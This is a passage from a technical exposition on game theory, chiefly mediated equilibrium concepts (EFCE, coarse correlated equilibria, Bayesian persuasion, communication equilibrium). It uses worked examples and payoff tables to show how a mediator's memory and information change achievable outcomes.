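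Before play begins, the mediator tosses one coin to choose a password colour and another to choose a decoy colour. Under its plan, a qualified applicant wears the password colour, an unqualified one wears the decoy colour, and the employer hires anyone wearing the password colour.

Suppose the mediator reveals the plan one move at a time. An unqualified applicant hears only the decoy colour, which tells her nothing about the password. Either badge gets her the job with probability 1/2, so she has no reason to disobey. When the employer hears "hire", the probability that the applicant is qualified is 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, and when he hears "turn away", he is certain she is not. He obeys in both cases and is right 75 percent of the time. No EFCE can improve on this, because an unqualified applicant who picks her badge by tossing a coin gets the job at least half as often as a qualified one.

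If the mediator hands over whole plans instead, the applicant can read the password even when she is unqualified, and she will wear it. Every other set of plans has the same problem, because both types of applicant would know the same things about the employer's plan, have the same two badges and want the same result. In equilibrium they therefore get the job equally often, and the employer is right only half the time, no better than guessing.

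EFCE has two coarse relatives. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games*, define all three by the point at which a player may break away from the mediator:

- In a normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE), she may do so only before the game starts. If she stays in, she must follow every recommendation to the end.
- In an extensive-form coarse correlated equilibrium (EFCCE), she may do so at any of her information sets, but before she hears the recommendation there.
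- In an EFCE, she may do so at any of her information sets after she hears the recommendation.

In each case, a player who leaves gets no further advice and acts as she likes from then on. The more she knows when she decides, the better she can tell when leaving would benefit her. Farina and colleagues, who introduced EFCCE, prove that every EFCE is also an EFCCE and that every EFCCE is also an NFCCE.

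The differences can be large. In one version of the Sheriff game, in which a smuggler and a sheriff bargain over a bribe, Farina and colleagues found that the highest total payoff was 9.08 under EFCE, 9.57 under EFCCE and 13.64 under NFCCE. In a small version of the card game Goofspiel, the highest total payoff was the same under all three.

### EFCE as a loss of memory

None of these definitions involves the mediator's memory, but Zhang and Sandholm showed that EFCE can also be described in terms of it. EFCE results when players can stay silent but cannot lie (full certification) and the mediator remembers only its transcript with the player it is addressing.

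1. As long as a player has been honest and obedient, her transcript lists her past information sets and actions, followed by her current information set, I.
2. She has perfect recall, so I already determines her past information sets and actions. The transcript tells the mediator nothing that I does not.
3. Apart from any randomizing, the mediator's strategy therefore amounts to naming one action for each of her information sets. The same holds for every other player, so the strategy is a complete plan for the whole game.
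4. A mediator that randomizes draws one of these complete plans before play starts and reveals it move by move. If a player disobeys and later moves again, her new information set doesn't fit her transcript, and the mediator stops advising her.

This is the EFCE of von Stengel and Forges. Players can still stay silent, but they gain nothing by it. A silent player acts without hearing the recommendation, but she could have heard it and acted the same way. Her silence doesn't affect what anyone else hears, because the mediator forgets it before speaking to them.

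The mediator cannot use the silence of the defendant's friend either, because when the judge's turn comes, the mediator doesn't know whether she spoke. The threat that kept the friend honest under perfect recall therefore no longer works.

### One draw for the whole game

Only the draw before play begins connects one player's recommendations to another's. In the office with a separate clerk for each player, every clerk holds a sealed copy of the same plan. The employer's clerk can look up what his colleague would have told the applicant, for example "red if qualified, blue if not", but not whether she was qualified, because she told his colleague that after the office had sealed the instructions.

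The employer's clerk can sometimes infer from the badge whether the applicant is qualified. If the plan has red for a qualified applicant and blue for an unqualified one, an obedient applicant wearing red must be qualified. If the plan has red for both, the clerk learns nothing from a red badge. The mediator would like the two colours always to differ, but then an unqualified applicant who heard "blue" would know that the password was red. The colours therefore have to be independent, and the employer ends up hiring half of the unqualified applicants. A mediator with perfect recall and an information advantage would not need the badges. It would remember whether the applicant was qualified and tell the employer, who would never make a mistake.

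Suppose instead that the clerks had no sealed instructions and each tossed his own coins whenever a player consulted him. A player could then learn nothing from her recommendation about what the others had heard. She would obey only if the recommended action was a best reply to their independent random choices. If this were true of every player, they would be in a Nash equilibrium, which they could reach without the mediator. In Aumann's game they could no longer get 5 each, and the employer would be right only half the time.

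A mediator with imperfect recall cannot carry the result of a random draw from one player's conversation to the next, so its strategy is a distribution over complete plans rather than a separate lottery for each information set. A mediator with perfect recall could randomize during play and remember the results.

### Adding private information

To turn EFCE into persuasion, we first give the mediator an information advantage. This alone changes nothing, because the players lose only the option to stay silent, which was of no use to them. We then let the mediator have private information, which can change a great deal.

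Write θ for the facts that only the mediator observes before play begins, and μ₀(θ) for their prior probability. Let π be a complete plan for every player, and let μ(π | θ) be the probability that the mediator draws π when the facts are θ. Whenever player i reaches an information set I, the mediator tells her the action that π names for her there, provided that she has obeyed so far. The rule μ is an imperfect-recall persuasion scheme if

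Σ_θ μ₀(θ) Σ_π μ(π | θ) [u_i(π, θ) − u_i(π′, θ)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every information set I of hers, every action a that the mediator might recommend there and every alternative way for her to play from I onwards. Here u_i(π, θ) is her expected payoff, averaged over chance moves, when everyone follows π. The plan π′ is what results if she follows π until she hears a at I and then switches to the alternative, while everyone else carries on obeying. If she never reaches I, or hears a different action there, π′ leads to the same result as π.

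When the mediator has no private information, this is the condition for an EFCE. When a single player moves once and has no private information, it is the obedience constraint from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

The recommendations to every player can depend on θ, so an imperfect-recall mediator forgets what it learned from players in earlier conversations but keeps what it found out for itself. If it had itself examined the evidence against the defendant, it could still use the prosecutor's rule and get the judge to convict 60 percent of the time.

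Under perfect recall, a dummy player could represent private information by reporting it to the mediator. This no longer works, because her report is part of the mediator's transcript with her, which the mediator doesn't have when it talks to anyone else. The model must therefore include private information directly in what the mediator observes.

Private information also weakens the argument about separate coin tosses. If the clerks all know θ, their recommendations can be correlated through θ even when each clerk randomizes independently. Any further correlation still requires the initial draw.

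### One signal before play begins

*Bayesian Persuasion with Sequential Games* (Celli, Coniglio and Gatti, 2019) studies a simpler arrangement, in which the mediator observes the state of the world and sends each receiver one private signal before the first move. The receivers then play a game tree without further signals from the mediator. Each signal can be a complete plan, for the same reason that a prosecutor can limit signals to recommendations.

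Celli and colleagues distinguish two standards of persuasion by when the receivers decide whether to follow their plans. A scheme is ex interim persuasive if each receiver wants to follow her plan after reading it, and ex ante persuasive if each is willing to promise to follow her plan before reading it, knowing only the prior and the mediator's rule. The ex interim standard extends normal-form correlated equilibrium to a mediator that knows the state, and the ex ante standard does the same for NFCCE.

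Their example has only one receiver. A firm that dominates a market wants to keep a newcomer out. The market is easy with probability 0.3 and hard otherwise, and only the incumbent knows which. The newcomer can enter, stay out or propose a partnership. The following payoffs, with the incumbent's first, fit the results that Celli and colleagues report:

| | Enter | Stay out | Partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
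| Easy market | −1, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Hard market | −1, −2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the paper's best ex ante scheme, the incumbent always recommends staying out of a hard market. In an easy market, it recommends entering or staying out with equal probability. Following this advice gives the newcomer an average payoff of 0.15 × 2 = 0.3. This equals the payoff from always proposing a partnership and exceeds the payoff from always entering, so the newcomer is willing to sign up. The incumbent gets 0.7.

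The scheme fails the ex interim standard. When the newcomer hears "stay out", there is still a 3 in 17 chance that the market is easy. Proposing a partnership is then better than staying out, since it earns 1 in an easy market and loses nothing in a hard one.

The best ex interim scheme recommends a partnership whenever the market is easy. If the market is hard, it recommends a partnership with probability 3/14 and staying out with probability 11/14. When the newcomer hears "partnership", it thinks the market is easy with probability 2/3, which makes it indifferent between proposing one and entering. When it hears "stay out", it knows the market is hard. The incumbent gets 0.7 × 11/14 = 0.55, and the newcomer's advance commitment would raise that by 27 percent. Celli and colleagues also construct a game with two receivers in which the ratio between the sender's payoffs under the two standards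 can be arbitrarily large.

The ex ante standard also makes the best scheme easier to compute. Celli and colleagues assume that each action has its own random type and that the types are independent. With two receivers, they show how to find the best ex ante scheme in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. The number of states can be exponentially large, since every combination of types is a separate state. Their method adds chance as an extra player with a constant payoff and reproduces that player's behaviour using only a manageable number of states. With three or more receivers, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP. Dughmi and Xu had already shown that under the ex interim standard the problem is intractable even with a single receiver.

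These advantages depend on the receivers keeping their promise even after reading plans they may not like. Celli and colleagues suggest that a contract or concern for their reputation could make them keep it, and give the example of bidders who agree to let an advertising platform coordinate their bids. Without something like this, the newcomer would break its promise as soon as it heard "stay out".

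The ex ante standard fits Zhang and Sandholm's framework, even though their mediator gives advice one move at a time, because a player who has promised to obey will follow her plan whether she gets it all at once or in pieces. Zhang and Sandholm therefore classify Celli and colleagues' ex ante scheme as a coarse form of imperfect-recall persuasion.

### The family of equilibrium notions

Zhang and Sandholm arrange 16 notions in a table according to what the mediator remembers, how players can mislead it, and when they can break away. The version below adds how often the employer can be right under each notion in the password game, where the mediator has no private information.

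| Mediator remembers | Players can | Break away only before play | Break away at a move, before the recommendation | Break away at a move, after the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current player's transcript | Lie or stay silent | NFCCE: 100% | Truthful EFCCE: 50% | Truthful EFCE: 50% |
| Current player's transcript | Only stay silent | NFCCE: 100% | EFCCE: 75% | EFCE: 75% |
| Current player's transcript | Do neither (information advantage) | Normal-form coarse imperfect-recall persuasion: 100% | Coarse imperfect-recall persuasion: 75% | Imperfect-recall persuasion: 75% |
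| Everything | Lie or stay silent | Normal-form coarse full certification: 100% | Coarse communication: 50% | Communication: 50% |
| Everything | Only stay silent | Normal-form coarse full certification: 100% | Coarse full certification: 100% | Full certification: 100% |
| Everything | Do neither (information advantage) | Normal-form coarse persuasion: 100% | Coarse persuasion: 100% | Persuasion: 100% |

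The "before play" column has only four notions because lying makes no difference there. A player who stays in has promised to be honest and obedient, and one who leaves never talks to the mediator.

The applicant in that column decides before she learns whether she is qualified. The mediator can now make the decoy differ from the password every time, so the employer is always right. If the applicant signs up, she gets the job with probability 1/2. If she refuses, she has to guess the password and again gets the job with probability 1/2, so she has no reason to refuse.

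Once the applicant can break away after learning her type, the 50 percent entries all come from lying. An unqualified applicant can claim to be qualified, and the mediator will treat her like a qualified one. Memory does not help, because the mediator would only remember the lie. In this game, a mediator that remembers everything but has to rely on the applicant's word therefore does worse (50 percent) than a forgetful one to which she cannot lie (75 percent).

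Zhang and Sandholm concede that some entries are not easy to motivate, notably the versions of correlated equilibrium in which players can lie. They also question how theorists apply the standard versions, arguing that if a mediator can hear from the players and remember what they say, a communication or certification equilibrium describes it better than a correlated one. This argument is persuasive for a mediator such as a ridesharing company that coordinates its drivers and has no reason to forget where they are, but less so for one that forgets on purpose to protect the players' confidences.

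The table covers only the extreme cases of lying, so it omits certification equilibria in which players can make some false claims but not others. It also omits normal-form correlated equilibrium and Celli and colleagues' ex interim standard, because the mediator in Zhang and Sandholm's framework recommends one action at a time and cannot give a player a whole plan.

Another omission is autonomous correlated equilibrium, which Forges introduced in 1986. In this version, the mediator gives advice in stages, but the players cannot send it messages and it cannot learn about the game in any other way. In the password game, it would not know whether the applicant was qualified, so both types would hear the same message and the employer would again be right only half the time.

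## What forgetting changes: worked examples

The witness and judge game is a made-up example, small enough to solve by hand. We can vary only what the mediator still knows when it speaks to the judge and see what happens to the conviction rate.

### The same case with and without memory

In the first example, the mediator has an information advantage. As before, y is the probability that the judge hears "convict" when the defendant is guilty, and x is the probability that she hears it when he is innocent. She obeys if 0.3y ≥ 0.7x. A mediator that remembers the witness's turn can use the prosecutor's rule, y = 1 and x = 3/7, which gives a conviction rate of 60 percent.

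A mediator that has forgotten cannot make x and y differ. When it speaks to the judge, it has only her information set, which is the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the plan it drew at random before play. His guilt is independent of that draw, so x and y must both equal some number c. The judge obeys a recommendation to convict only if 0.3c ≥ 0.7c, which requires c = 0. The mediator therefore never recommends conviction, and she acquits everyone.

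Letting the judge promise in advance to obey would not help. Her chance of a just verdict would then be 0.3c + 0.7(1 − c) = 0.7 − 0.4c, and she can get 0.7 without promising by acquitting everyone.

Now suppose that the mediator still forgets the witness but sees the facts afresh at the judge's turn, perhaps in the case file. It can again choose x and y separately, and the conviction rate returns to 60 percent. The rate depends on what the mediator knows when it addresses the judge, whether it remembers this from an earlier conversation or has just learned it.

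The mediator doesn't have to remember much. The witness's clerk could run the lottery on the spot and pass on a slip marked "convict" or "acquit", without recording whether the defendant was guilty.

The memory can also be unreliable. Suppose the record of the witness's turn survives with probability r, whether or not the defendant is guilty, and the judge's clerk otherwise finds a blank page. The clerk recommends acquittal if the record says "innocent" and conviction otherwise. The judge then hears "convict" about every guilty defendant and a share 1 − r of the innocent ones. She obeys if that share is at most 3/7. When r is 4/7, the conviction rate is 60 percent and the clerk doesn't need to toss a coin, because the loss of records already provides the randomness. When r is lower, he must also recommend acquittal after some of the blanks, and the highest possible conviction rate falls to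 1.05r.

### When the mediator has to ask

In the next example, the mediator keeps its memory but loses its information advantage, so it depends on the witness's report. The probability of conviction is now y after she reports "guilty" and x after she reports "innocent", and it is still z after silence.

Suppose she wants a conviction whatever the facts, just as the mediator does. If she can lie, she is as useless to the mediator as the defendant's friend, because she too is honest in both cases only if x = y, which makes the conviction rate 0.

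Corrao and Dai (2023) study the general problem in *The Bounds of Mediated Communication*. In their model, the informed party cares only about what the receiver does. The mediator works for the informed party and can commit to a rule but cannot check the report. Corrao and Dai prove that the informed party's payoff must then have zero covariance with the receiver's posterior belief. If high beliefs in guilt went with high payoffs, for example, nobody would report innocence. The prosecutor's rule violates this condition because it produces a belief of 0.5 and a payoff of 1 in 60 percent of cases, and a belief and payoff of 0 in the rest, so the covariance is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.12.

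Corrao and Dai also compare mediation with cheap talk, in which the informed party speaks directly to the receiver and nobody can commit to anything. They show that whenever persuasion does better than cheap talk, a mediator that cannot check reports does worse than persuasion. But it does not necessarily do as badly as in the judge's case.

In one of their examples, an online seller knows whether a product suits general users or specialists and wants to sell as many copies as possible. There are two general users and one specialist, and each buys if she thinks the chance that it suits her is at least 1/3. Suppose they all start with a probability of 0.2 that it suits specialists. The seller can then sell two copies, and talking to the buyers directly would not raise this. A platform that knew the truth could raise the average to 2.6. A platform that has to ask the seller can reach 7/3, about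 2.33, with the following rule:

| Seller's report | Platform's announcement | Copies sold |
|---|---|---|
| "General" | "General" with probability 2/3 | 2 |
| "General" | "Could be either" with probability 1/3 | 3 |
| "Specialist" | "Could be either" with probability 2/3 | 3 |
| "Specialist" | "Specialist" with probability 1/3 | 1 |

After the announcement "could be either", the buyers put the probability of a specialist product at exactly 1/3, so all three buy. Both reports lead to 7/3 sales on average, so the seller has no reason to lie. The announcement "specialist" reduces sales, and the risk of it deters the seller from reporting a general product as a specialist one. The mediator in the judge's case has no such deterrent. A witness who wants a conviction is never worse off when the judge becomes surer of guilt, so nothing can offset the benefit of reporting "guilty".

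The outcome improves if the witness can stay silent but cannot lie. She tells the truth as long as y ≥ z and x ≥ z. The mediator answers silence with acquittal (z = 0) and uses the prosecutor's rule for her reports. Reporting that the defendant is innocent still gives her a 3/7 chance of the conviction she wants, whereas silence gives her none. The judge convicts 60 percent of defendants, but would have convicted only the guilty 30 percent if the witness had shown her evidence to the judge directly. The mediator doubles the rate by passing on less than the witness has proved.

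Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Mediated Disclosure*, prove that for any receiver, the mediator can induce every outcome that satisfies the receiver's obedience constraints if the informed party wants the same thing in every state and always has a message that she could not have sent in any other state. The mediator answers silence, and any other message the scheme does not call for, with whichever of the scheme's actions the informed party likes least. If even one state has no message unique to it, there are receivers for whom the mediator cannot induce all of these outcomes.

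With a given receiver, weaker evidence may be enough. Suppose the witness who wants a conviction has a document that proves guilt when the defendant is guilty, and nothing to show when he is innocent. The mediator can recommend conviction whenever it sees the document and with probability 3/7 when it doesn't, and the conviction rate is again 60 percent. But if she can prove only innocence, she will do so only if the proof makes conviction at least as likely as silence does. She is always silent when the defendant is guilty, so this requires x ≥ y, and the judge acquits everyone. The evidence has to be available in the state where the witness gets her better result, because otherwise she could send the same message in the other state and get that result there too.

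Finally, suppose the witness wants a just verdict. She reports truthfully that a defendant is guilty if y ≥ x. The same condition makes her report truthfully that a defendant is innocent, because she wants him acquitted. The prosecutor's rule satisfies it, so the conviction rate is 60 percent even if she can lie. She may well dislike the rule, since it convicts innocent people, but lying would only make the verdicts less just. For example, calling an innocent defendant guilty would raise his chance of conviction from 3/7 to 1.

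To keep the witness talking, the mediator must respond to her silence in a way that leads to conviction with probability at least 3/7. If silence led to acquittal, she would say nothing whenever the defendant was innocent, and he would go free every time. A response to silence that works with one witness can therefore make the scheme fail with another, as the following table of conviction rates shows.

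| What the witness wants | Rate if she can lie | Rate if she can only stay silent | Values of z that support the prosecutor's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conviction | 0% | 60% | 0 to 3/7 |
| An acquittal | 0% | 60% | 1 only |
| A just verdict | 60% | 60% | 3/7 to 1 |
| An unjust verdict | 0% | 0% | None |

The witness in the last row would report guilt only if z = 1 and innocence only if z is at most 3/7. Whitmeyer and Zhang rule out such conflicts by assuming that the informed party never ranks two actions in opposite ways in different states, so some reply to silence is worst for her in every state. The witness who wants a just verdict also violates this assumption, but her case creates no conflict because she and the judge both want conviction to be more likely for the guilty.

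If the mediator forgot the witness's report before speaking to the judge, every rate in the two columns would be zero.

### Why memory cannot hurt the mediator

With an information advantage, the remembering mediator did better than the forgetful one in the witness and judge game. In other games the two may do equally well. But if both observe the same things, whether or not these include the players' past actions, the remembering mediator can induce every outcome that the forgetful one can, so it never does worse.

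1. Take any persuasion scheme for the forgetful mediator. The mediator draws a complete set of instructions before play, and these name a recommendation for everything it might know when it speaks to a player.
2. The remembering mediator draws instructions from the same distribution and keeps them. At each turn, it knows everything that the forgetful mediator would know, and possibly more. It ignores the rest and gives the recommendation that the instructions name.
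3. Each player hears the same recommendations with the same probabilities as before. This is also true after someone has disobeyed, because the remembering mediator then stops advising her in exactly the cases where the forgetful one would.
4. The players have no new ways to deviate, since a mediator with an information advantage does not ask them for anything. Each form of disobedience therefore has the same payoff as before. If none was profitable with the forgetful mediator, none is profitable now, and the probabilities over the leaves of the tree are the same.

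In Zhang and Sandholm's terms, remembering splits the mediator's information sets in the augmented game into smaller ones. A mediator that can tell several positions apart can still use a strategy that treats them alike.

Step 2 requires the mediator to commit to ignoring some of what it knows, and the players to believe that it will. Alice's investment bot had no such commitment, which is why a better memory left both of them worse off.

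The argument is about what the mediator can get players to do, and the mediator uses that influence for its own benefit. The judge gives a just verdict 70 percent of the time whether the mediator remembers or forgets, but an innocent defendant's chance of conviction rises from 0 to 3/7 when the mediator remembers.

The result also requires both mediators to observe the same things. The forgetful mediator, who can read the case file, gets a conviction 60 percent of the time, while a mediator who remembers but has to ask a lying witness never gets one.

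Memory adds nothing for the mediator in games where every player sees all the earlier moves. The current player's information set already contains everything the mediator could have learned in earlier conversations, and the mediator can work out what it recommended to the other players from the plan it drew before play.

### Why EFCE and communication equilibrium are not ranked

Among the older notions, communication equilibrium and EFCE differ in more than memory, so the same argument does not show that communication equilibrium can achieve everything that EFCE can. In a communication equilibrium the mediator remembers, but the players can lie to it, which they cannot do in an EFCE. The extra memory helps the mediator and the lying hurts it, and either effect can be larger.

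| Game | EFCE | Communication equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Witness and judge, with an indifferent witness: conviction rate | 0% | 60% |
| Password game: how often the employer is right | 75% | 50% |

The indifferent witness has no reason to lie, so only the memory matters. In the password game, the applicant is free to lie, which makes the memory useless. Each notion allows an outcome that the other rules out, so neither notion's set of outcomes contains the other's.

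Zhang (2024), in *New Solution Concepts, Algorithms, and Applications for Extensive-Form Games*, maps these notions with arrows that each change one feature. Giving the EFCE mediator a memory leads to full certification and can only add outcomes; then allowing the players to lie leads to communication equilibrium and can only remove outcomes. The two versions of persuasion, which Zhang calls "Bayes EFCE" (imperfect recall) and "Bayes PI-EFCE" (perfect recall), differ only in the mediator's memory, so they can be ranked. "PI" stands for "perfect information", although the mediator need not have it.

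The definition of EFCE rules out a mediator that remembers. *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (von Stengel and Forges, 2008) defines it using a device that generates one move for each information set before the game starts. The judge has only one information set, so the device generates only one verdict for her, whereas a mediator that remembered could give her different advice in the guilty and innocent cases. This is why Zhang insists that the mediator's recommendations can form a correlated equilibrium only if it forgets what it has observed about the other players.

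### A published example

Zhang and Sandholm use an example of their own to show the difference between a forgetful mediator and one with perfect recall. Two players face one of four equally likely situations.

- In branch 1, player 1 may exit, which gives her 0 and player 2 a payoff of 1. If she stays, they play matching pennies. Player 2 secretly chooses heads or tails, player 1 then chooses without seeing his choice, and one of them wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.
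- Branch 2 is the same with the players' roles reversed.
- In the two remaining branches, called heads and tails, player 1 has to guess which of the two she is in. Both players get 1 if she is right and 0 if she is wrong.

Under the proposed persuasion scheme, both players exit when they can, and the mediator tells player 1 whether she is in heads or tails. If either player doesn't exit, the mediator recommends that both choose at random in matching pennies. A player who stays in therefore expects a payoff of 0, the same as if she had exited, so she gains nothing by disobeying. The table compares this scheme with three other ways of playing, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

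| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody exits; player 1 guesses blindly | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| Both exit; player 1 guesses blindly | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Everyone sees everything | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Persuasion scheme | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3/4, 3/4 |

In the third row's version of the game, the players can see all earlier moves, including those of chance. The second player to choose in matching pennies therefore always wins. She is also the player who could have exited, so nobody exits.

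Zhang and Sandholm state that every normal-form coarse correlated equilibrium (NFCCE) gives each player exactly 1/2, both in the original game and in the version where everyone sees everything. This is true of the second version but false of the original game, where the first row of the table is a counterexample. If nobody ever exits and both players make all their choices at random, neither can gain by changing her strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium and therefore an NFCCE. It gives each player only 1/4.

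To find the correct range, let e₁ be the probability that player 1 exits in branch 1, and e₂ the probability that player 2 exits in branch 2.

1. Player 1 can refuse to deal with the mediator, never exit, and make all her choices at random. She then expects 0 in branch 1, e₂ in branch 2 and one correct guess across heads and tails. Her equilibrium payoff must therefore be at least (1 + e₂)/4.
2. By the same reasoning, player 2's payoff must be at least (1 + e₁)/4. He has no influence on player 1's guesses, and these are right half the time whatever plan she follows.
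3. Each exit creates a total payoff of 1, matching pennies creates a total of 0, and a correct guess creates 2. The players' payoffs therefore add up to (2 + e₁ + e₂)/4, which is exactly the sum of the two minimums.

Neither player can get more than her minimum without pushing the other below hers, so in every NFCCE player 1 gets exactly (1 + e₂)/4 and player 2 gets (1 + e₁)/4. These payoffs can be anywhere from 1/4 to 1/2. The paper's conclusion still holds after the correction, since 3/4 is better for both players than any NFCCE.

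The example is less clearly about memory. Both players already get 1/2 if they exit and player 1 guesses blindly, so the gain from 1/2 to 3/4 comes entirely from telling her which way to guess. The mediator must therefore know whether chance picked heads or tails. An information advantage doesn't supply this knowledge, because both possibilities lie in player 1's information set when she guesses. The mediator must have private information from observing chance's move directly, and it uses nothing from an earlier conversation.

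A forgetful mediator with the same private information could therefore run the same scheme. It would draw the random choices for matching pennies before play, tell both players to exit, and name the correct guess. Each player would again get 3/4. The mediators in NFCCE and persuasion differ in both what they see and what they remember, but the difference in payoffs here comes entirely from what they see.

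The example shows the value of selective disclosure. The best result is 1/2 each whether the players learn nothing or see everything. The mediator reaches 3/4 by revealing heads or tails while keeping the choices in matching pennies secret.

Zhang and Sandholm also mention a variant in which a dummy player observes the facts and reports them to the mediator, which does isolate the effect of memory if the mediator has an information advantage and no observations of its own. The dummy has a forced move in the heads and tails branches, just before player 1 guesses, and knows which branch it is. The mediator learns the answer at the dummy's turn and needs it at player 1's. If it remembers, each player gets 3/4 as before. If it forgets, the plan it drew before play can contain only one guess for player 1's information set. That guess is right half the time, so the mediator can secure at most 1/2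 for each player.

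## Whether the mediator sees what players have done

A mediator can remember only what it has learned, and even one with an information advantage does not always learn what the players have done. In Zhang and Sandholm's model, if no other player observes an action and the player who took it does not move again, the mediator never learns of the action.

This happens in the earlier game in which player 2 chooses L or R without seeing whether player 1 has chosen T or B (her payoff comes first):

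| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| B | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a communication equilibrium of this game, the players get only 1 each. Taking away player 1's ability to lie doesn't raise these payoffs. Each player has only one information set, so the mediator learns nothing from an information advantage. The mediator remembers recommending T but cannot tell whether player 1 complied, so she still plays B, and player 2 replies with R. Makris and Renou point out that correlated equilibrium and EFCE also allow only this outcome.

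### A mediator that sees every move

Makris and Renou (2023), in *Information design in multistage games*, the published version of their 2021 paper, study a mediator that knows everything that has happened so far. They start from the Bayes correlated equilibrium, which Bergemann and Morris defined for games with a single round. In such a game, the mediator knows the state ω and the list t of all the players' types, and it recommends the list of actions a with probability σ(a | ω, t). If q(ω, t) is the prior probability, the rule σ is a Bayes correlated equilibrium when

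Σ q(ω, t) σ(a | ω, t) [u_i(a, ω) − u_i(b_i, a_−i, ω)] ≥ 0

for every player i, every type t_i, every recommended action a_i and every alternative b_i. The sum runs over the states and over the other players' types and actions.

With several stages, the mediator needs a separate rule for each stage. Its recommendations can depend on all states so far, all the private signals that the game has given the players, all past actions and all its own past recommendations. Write μ for the whole collection of rules and d for the strategies in which everyone obeys. Then μ is a multistage Bayes correlated equilibrium if

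u_i(μ, e_i, d_−i) ≤ u_i(μ, d)

for every player i and every other strategy e_i, which may depend on anything she has seen, done or heard. The mediator also has a recommendation ready for positions that play reaches only if someone disobeys. Those recommendations let it deter disobedience that the other players cannot see.

### Getting player 1 more than 2

Suppose the mediator wants player 1 to do as well as possible. It could tell player 2 what player 1 has played. He would then answer T with L, which gives him 2 instead of 1, and B with R, which gives him 1 instead of 0. Player 1 would get 2 from T and 1 from B, so she would play T, and each player would get 2.

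Makris and Renou find a better scheme for her. The mediator recommends T or B to player 1, each with probability 1/2, and recommends L to player 2 only if player 1 obeyed.

| Player 1 hears | Player 1 plays | Player 2 hears | Payoffs if he obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | L | 2, 2 |
| T | B | R | 1, 1 |
| B | B | L | 3, 0 |
| B | T | R | 0, 1 |

Player 1 obeys both recommendations, since disobeying would lower her payoff by 1 if she hears T and by 3 if she hears B. When player 2 hears L, he knows that she obeyed but not which action she took. He thinks T and B equally likely, so L gives him 1 on average, the same as R, and he is willing to obey. He should never hear R, but if he does, R is a best reply as long as he thinks B at least as likely as T. On average, player 1 gets 5/2 and player 2 gets 1.

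No other way of informing the players gives player 1 a higher average payoff. Player 2 can always play R, which gives him a payoff of 1 whatever player 1 has done, so his average payoff must be at least 1. In every cell of the payoff table, player 1's payoff plus half of player 2's is at most 3, so her average payoff is at most 3 − 1/2 = 5/2.

Makris and Renou also work out everything the mediator could achieve in games like this, where player 1 acts once, player 2 then acts once and there is no uncertain state. A distribution over outcomes is possible exactly when it meets two conditions:

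- Each action that player 1 hears must give her, on average, at least the best payoff she could guarantee herself if player 2 saw her action and answered it in the way that was worst for her.
- Each action that player 2 hears must be a best reply to his belief about what she did.

Here player 1 can guarantee herself 1 by playing B. If p(T, L) is the probability that the players end up at T and L, and similarly for the other cells, the conditions become p(T, L) ≥ p(T, R), p(T, L) ≥ p(B, L) and p(B, R) ≥ p(T, R). The scheme above sets p(T, L) = p(B, L) = 1/2, which puts as much weight on (B, L), player 1's favourite cell, as player 2 will accept.

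### Seeing instead of remembering

The rule for player 2 compares player 1's action with the recommendation she received, but the mediator does not have to remember that recommendation if a single coin flip before play fixes the instructions for both players. If the coin lands heads, the mediator recommends T to player 1, then L to player 2 if player 1 plays T and R if she plays B. If it lands tails, the mediator recommends B to player 1, then L to player 2 if player 1 plays B and R if she plays T. In the office with a separate clerk for each player, player 2's clerk can follow his sealed copy of the instructions without contacting player 1's clerk, provided that he sees player 1's action.

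In an EFCE, the mediator also draws a plan before play, but the plan contains only one action for each information set. Player 2 has just one information set, so the recommended action must be the same after T and B. In Makris and Renou's scheme, the instructions depend on what player 1 did, even though player 2 cannot see it.

The draw is still valuable. Suppose player 2's clerk sees the action but has no copy of the instructions. He doesn't know whether the mediator recommended B, so he must respond to B with the same probabilities either way. If player 1 ever plays T, then T must give her at least as much as B would, and T never gives her more than 2. If she always plays B, player 2 always plays R and she gets 1. So her average payoff is at most 2.

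| What the mediator knows when it addresses player 2 | Player 1's highest average payoff |
|---|---|
| Neither her action nor what it recommended to her | 1 |
| Only what it recommended to her | 1 |
| Only her action | 2 |
| Both | 5/2 |

A mediator with perfect recall that cannot see the action is in the second row. A forgetful mediator that can see the action is in the last row, because it can recover what it recommended from the draw made before play. If the mediator saw the action when player 1 took it but forgot it before player 2's turn, it would be in the second row.

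The draw can also replace the mediator's record of its own recommendations in longer games. Makris and Renou define a feedback rule as a set of instructions that gives a recommendation for every possible history of states, signals and actions. If the mediator draws one of these rules before play and sees the whole history at each turn, it can work out everything it has already recommended.

### Every way of informing the players

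These results are useful even if nobody knows everything. Makris and Renou call their mediator a metaphor for whatever arrangement determines what the players learn. In the example, player 1 could receive one of two private signals, t or b, with equal probability. Player 2 could then receive the signal l if player 1 played T after t or B after b, and r otherwise. If the players treat these signals as recommendations, their payoffs are 5/2 and 1.

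The general result concerns a base game Γ and its expansions. An expansion has the same moves and payoffs as Γ but gives the players extra private signals, whose probabilities at each stage can depend on everything that has happened up to then. Makris and Renou prove that

BCE(Γ) = ⋃ BNE(Γ′),

where the union covers every expansion Γ′ of Γ. The left-hand side is the set of probability distributions over states, signals and actions that arise in the multistage Bayes correlated equilibria of Γ. The right-hand side is the set that arises in the Bayes–Nash equilibria of all its expansions, in which players choose best replies given their private information. Bergemann and Morris had proved the same equivalence for games with a single round.

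One half of the proof treats the mediator's recommendations as extra signals, as in the example. The other half reuses the earlier argument with a dummy player who observes everything.

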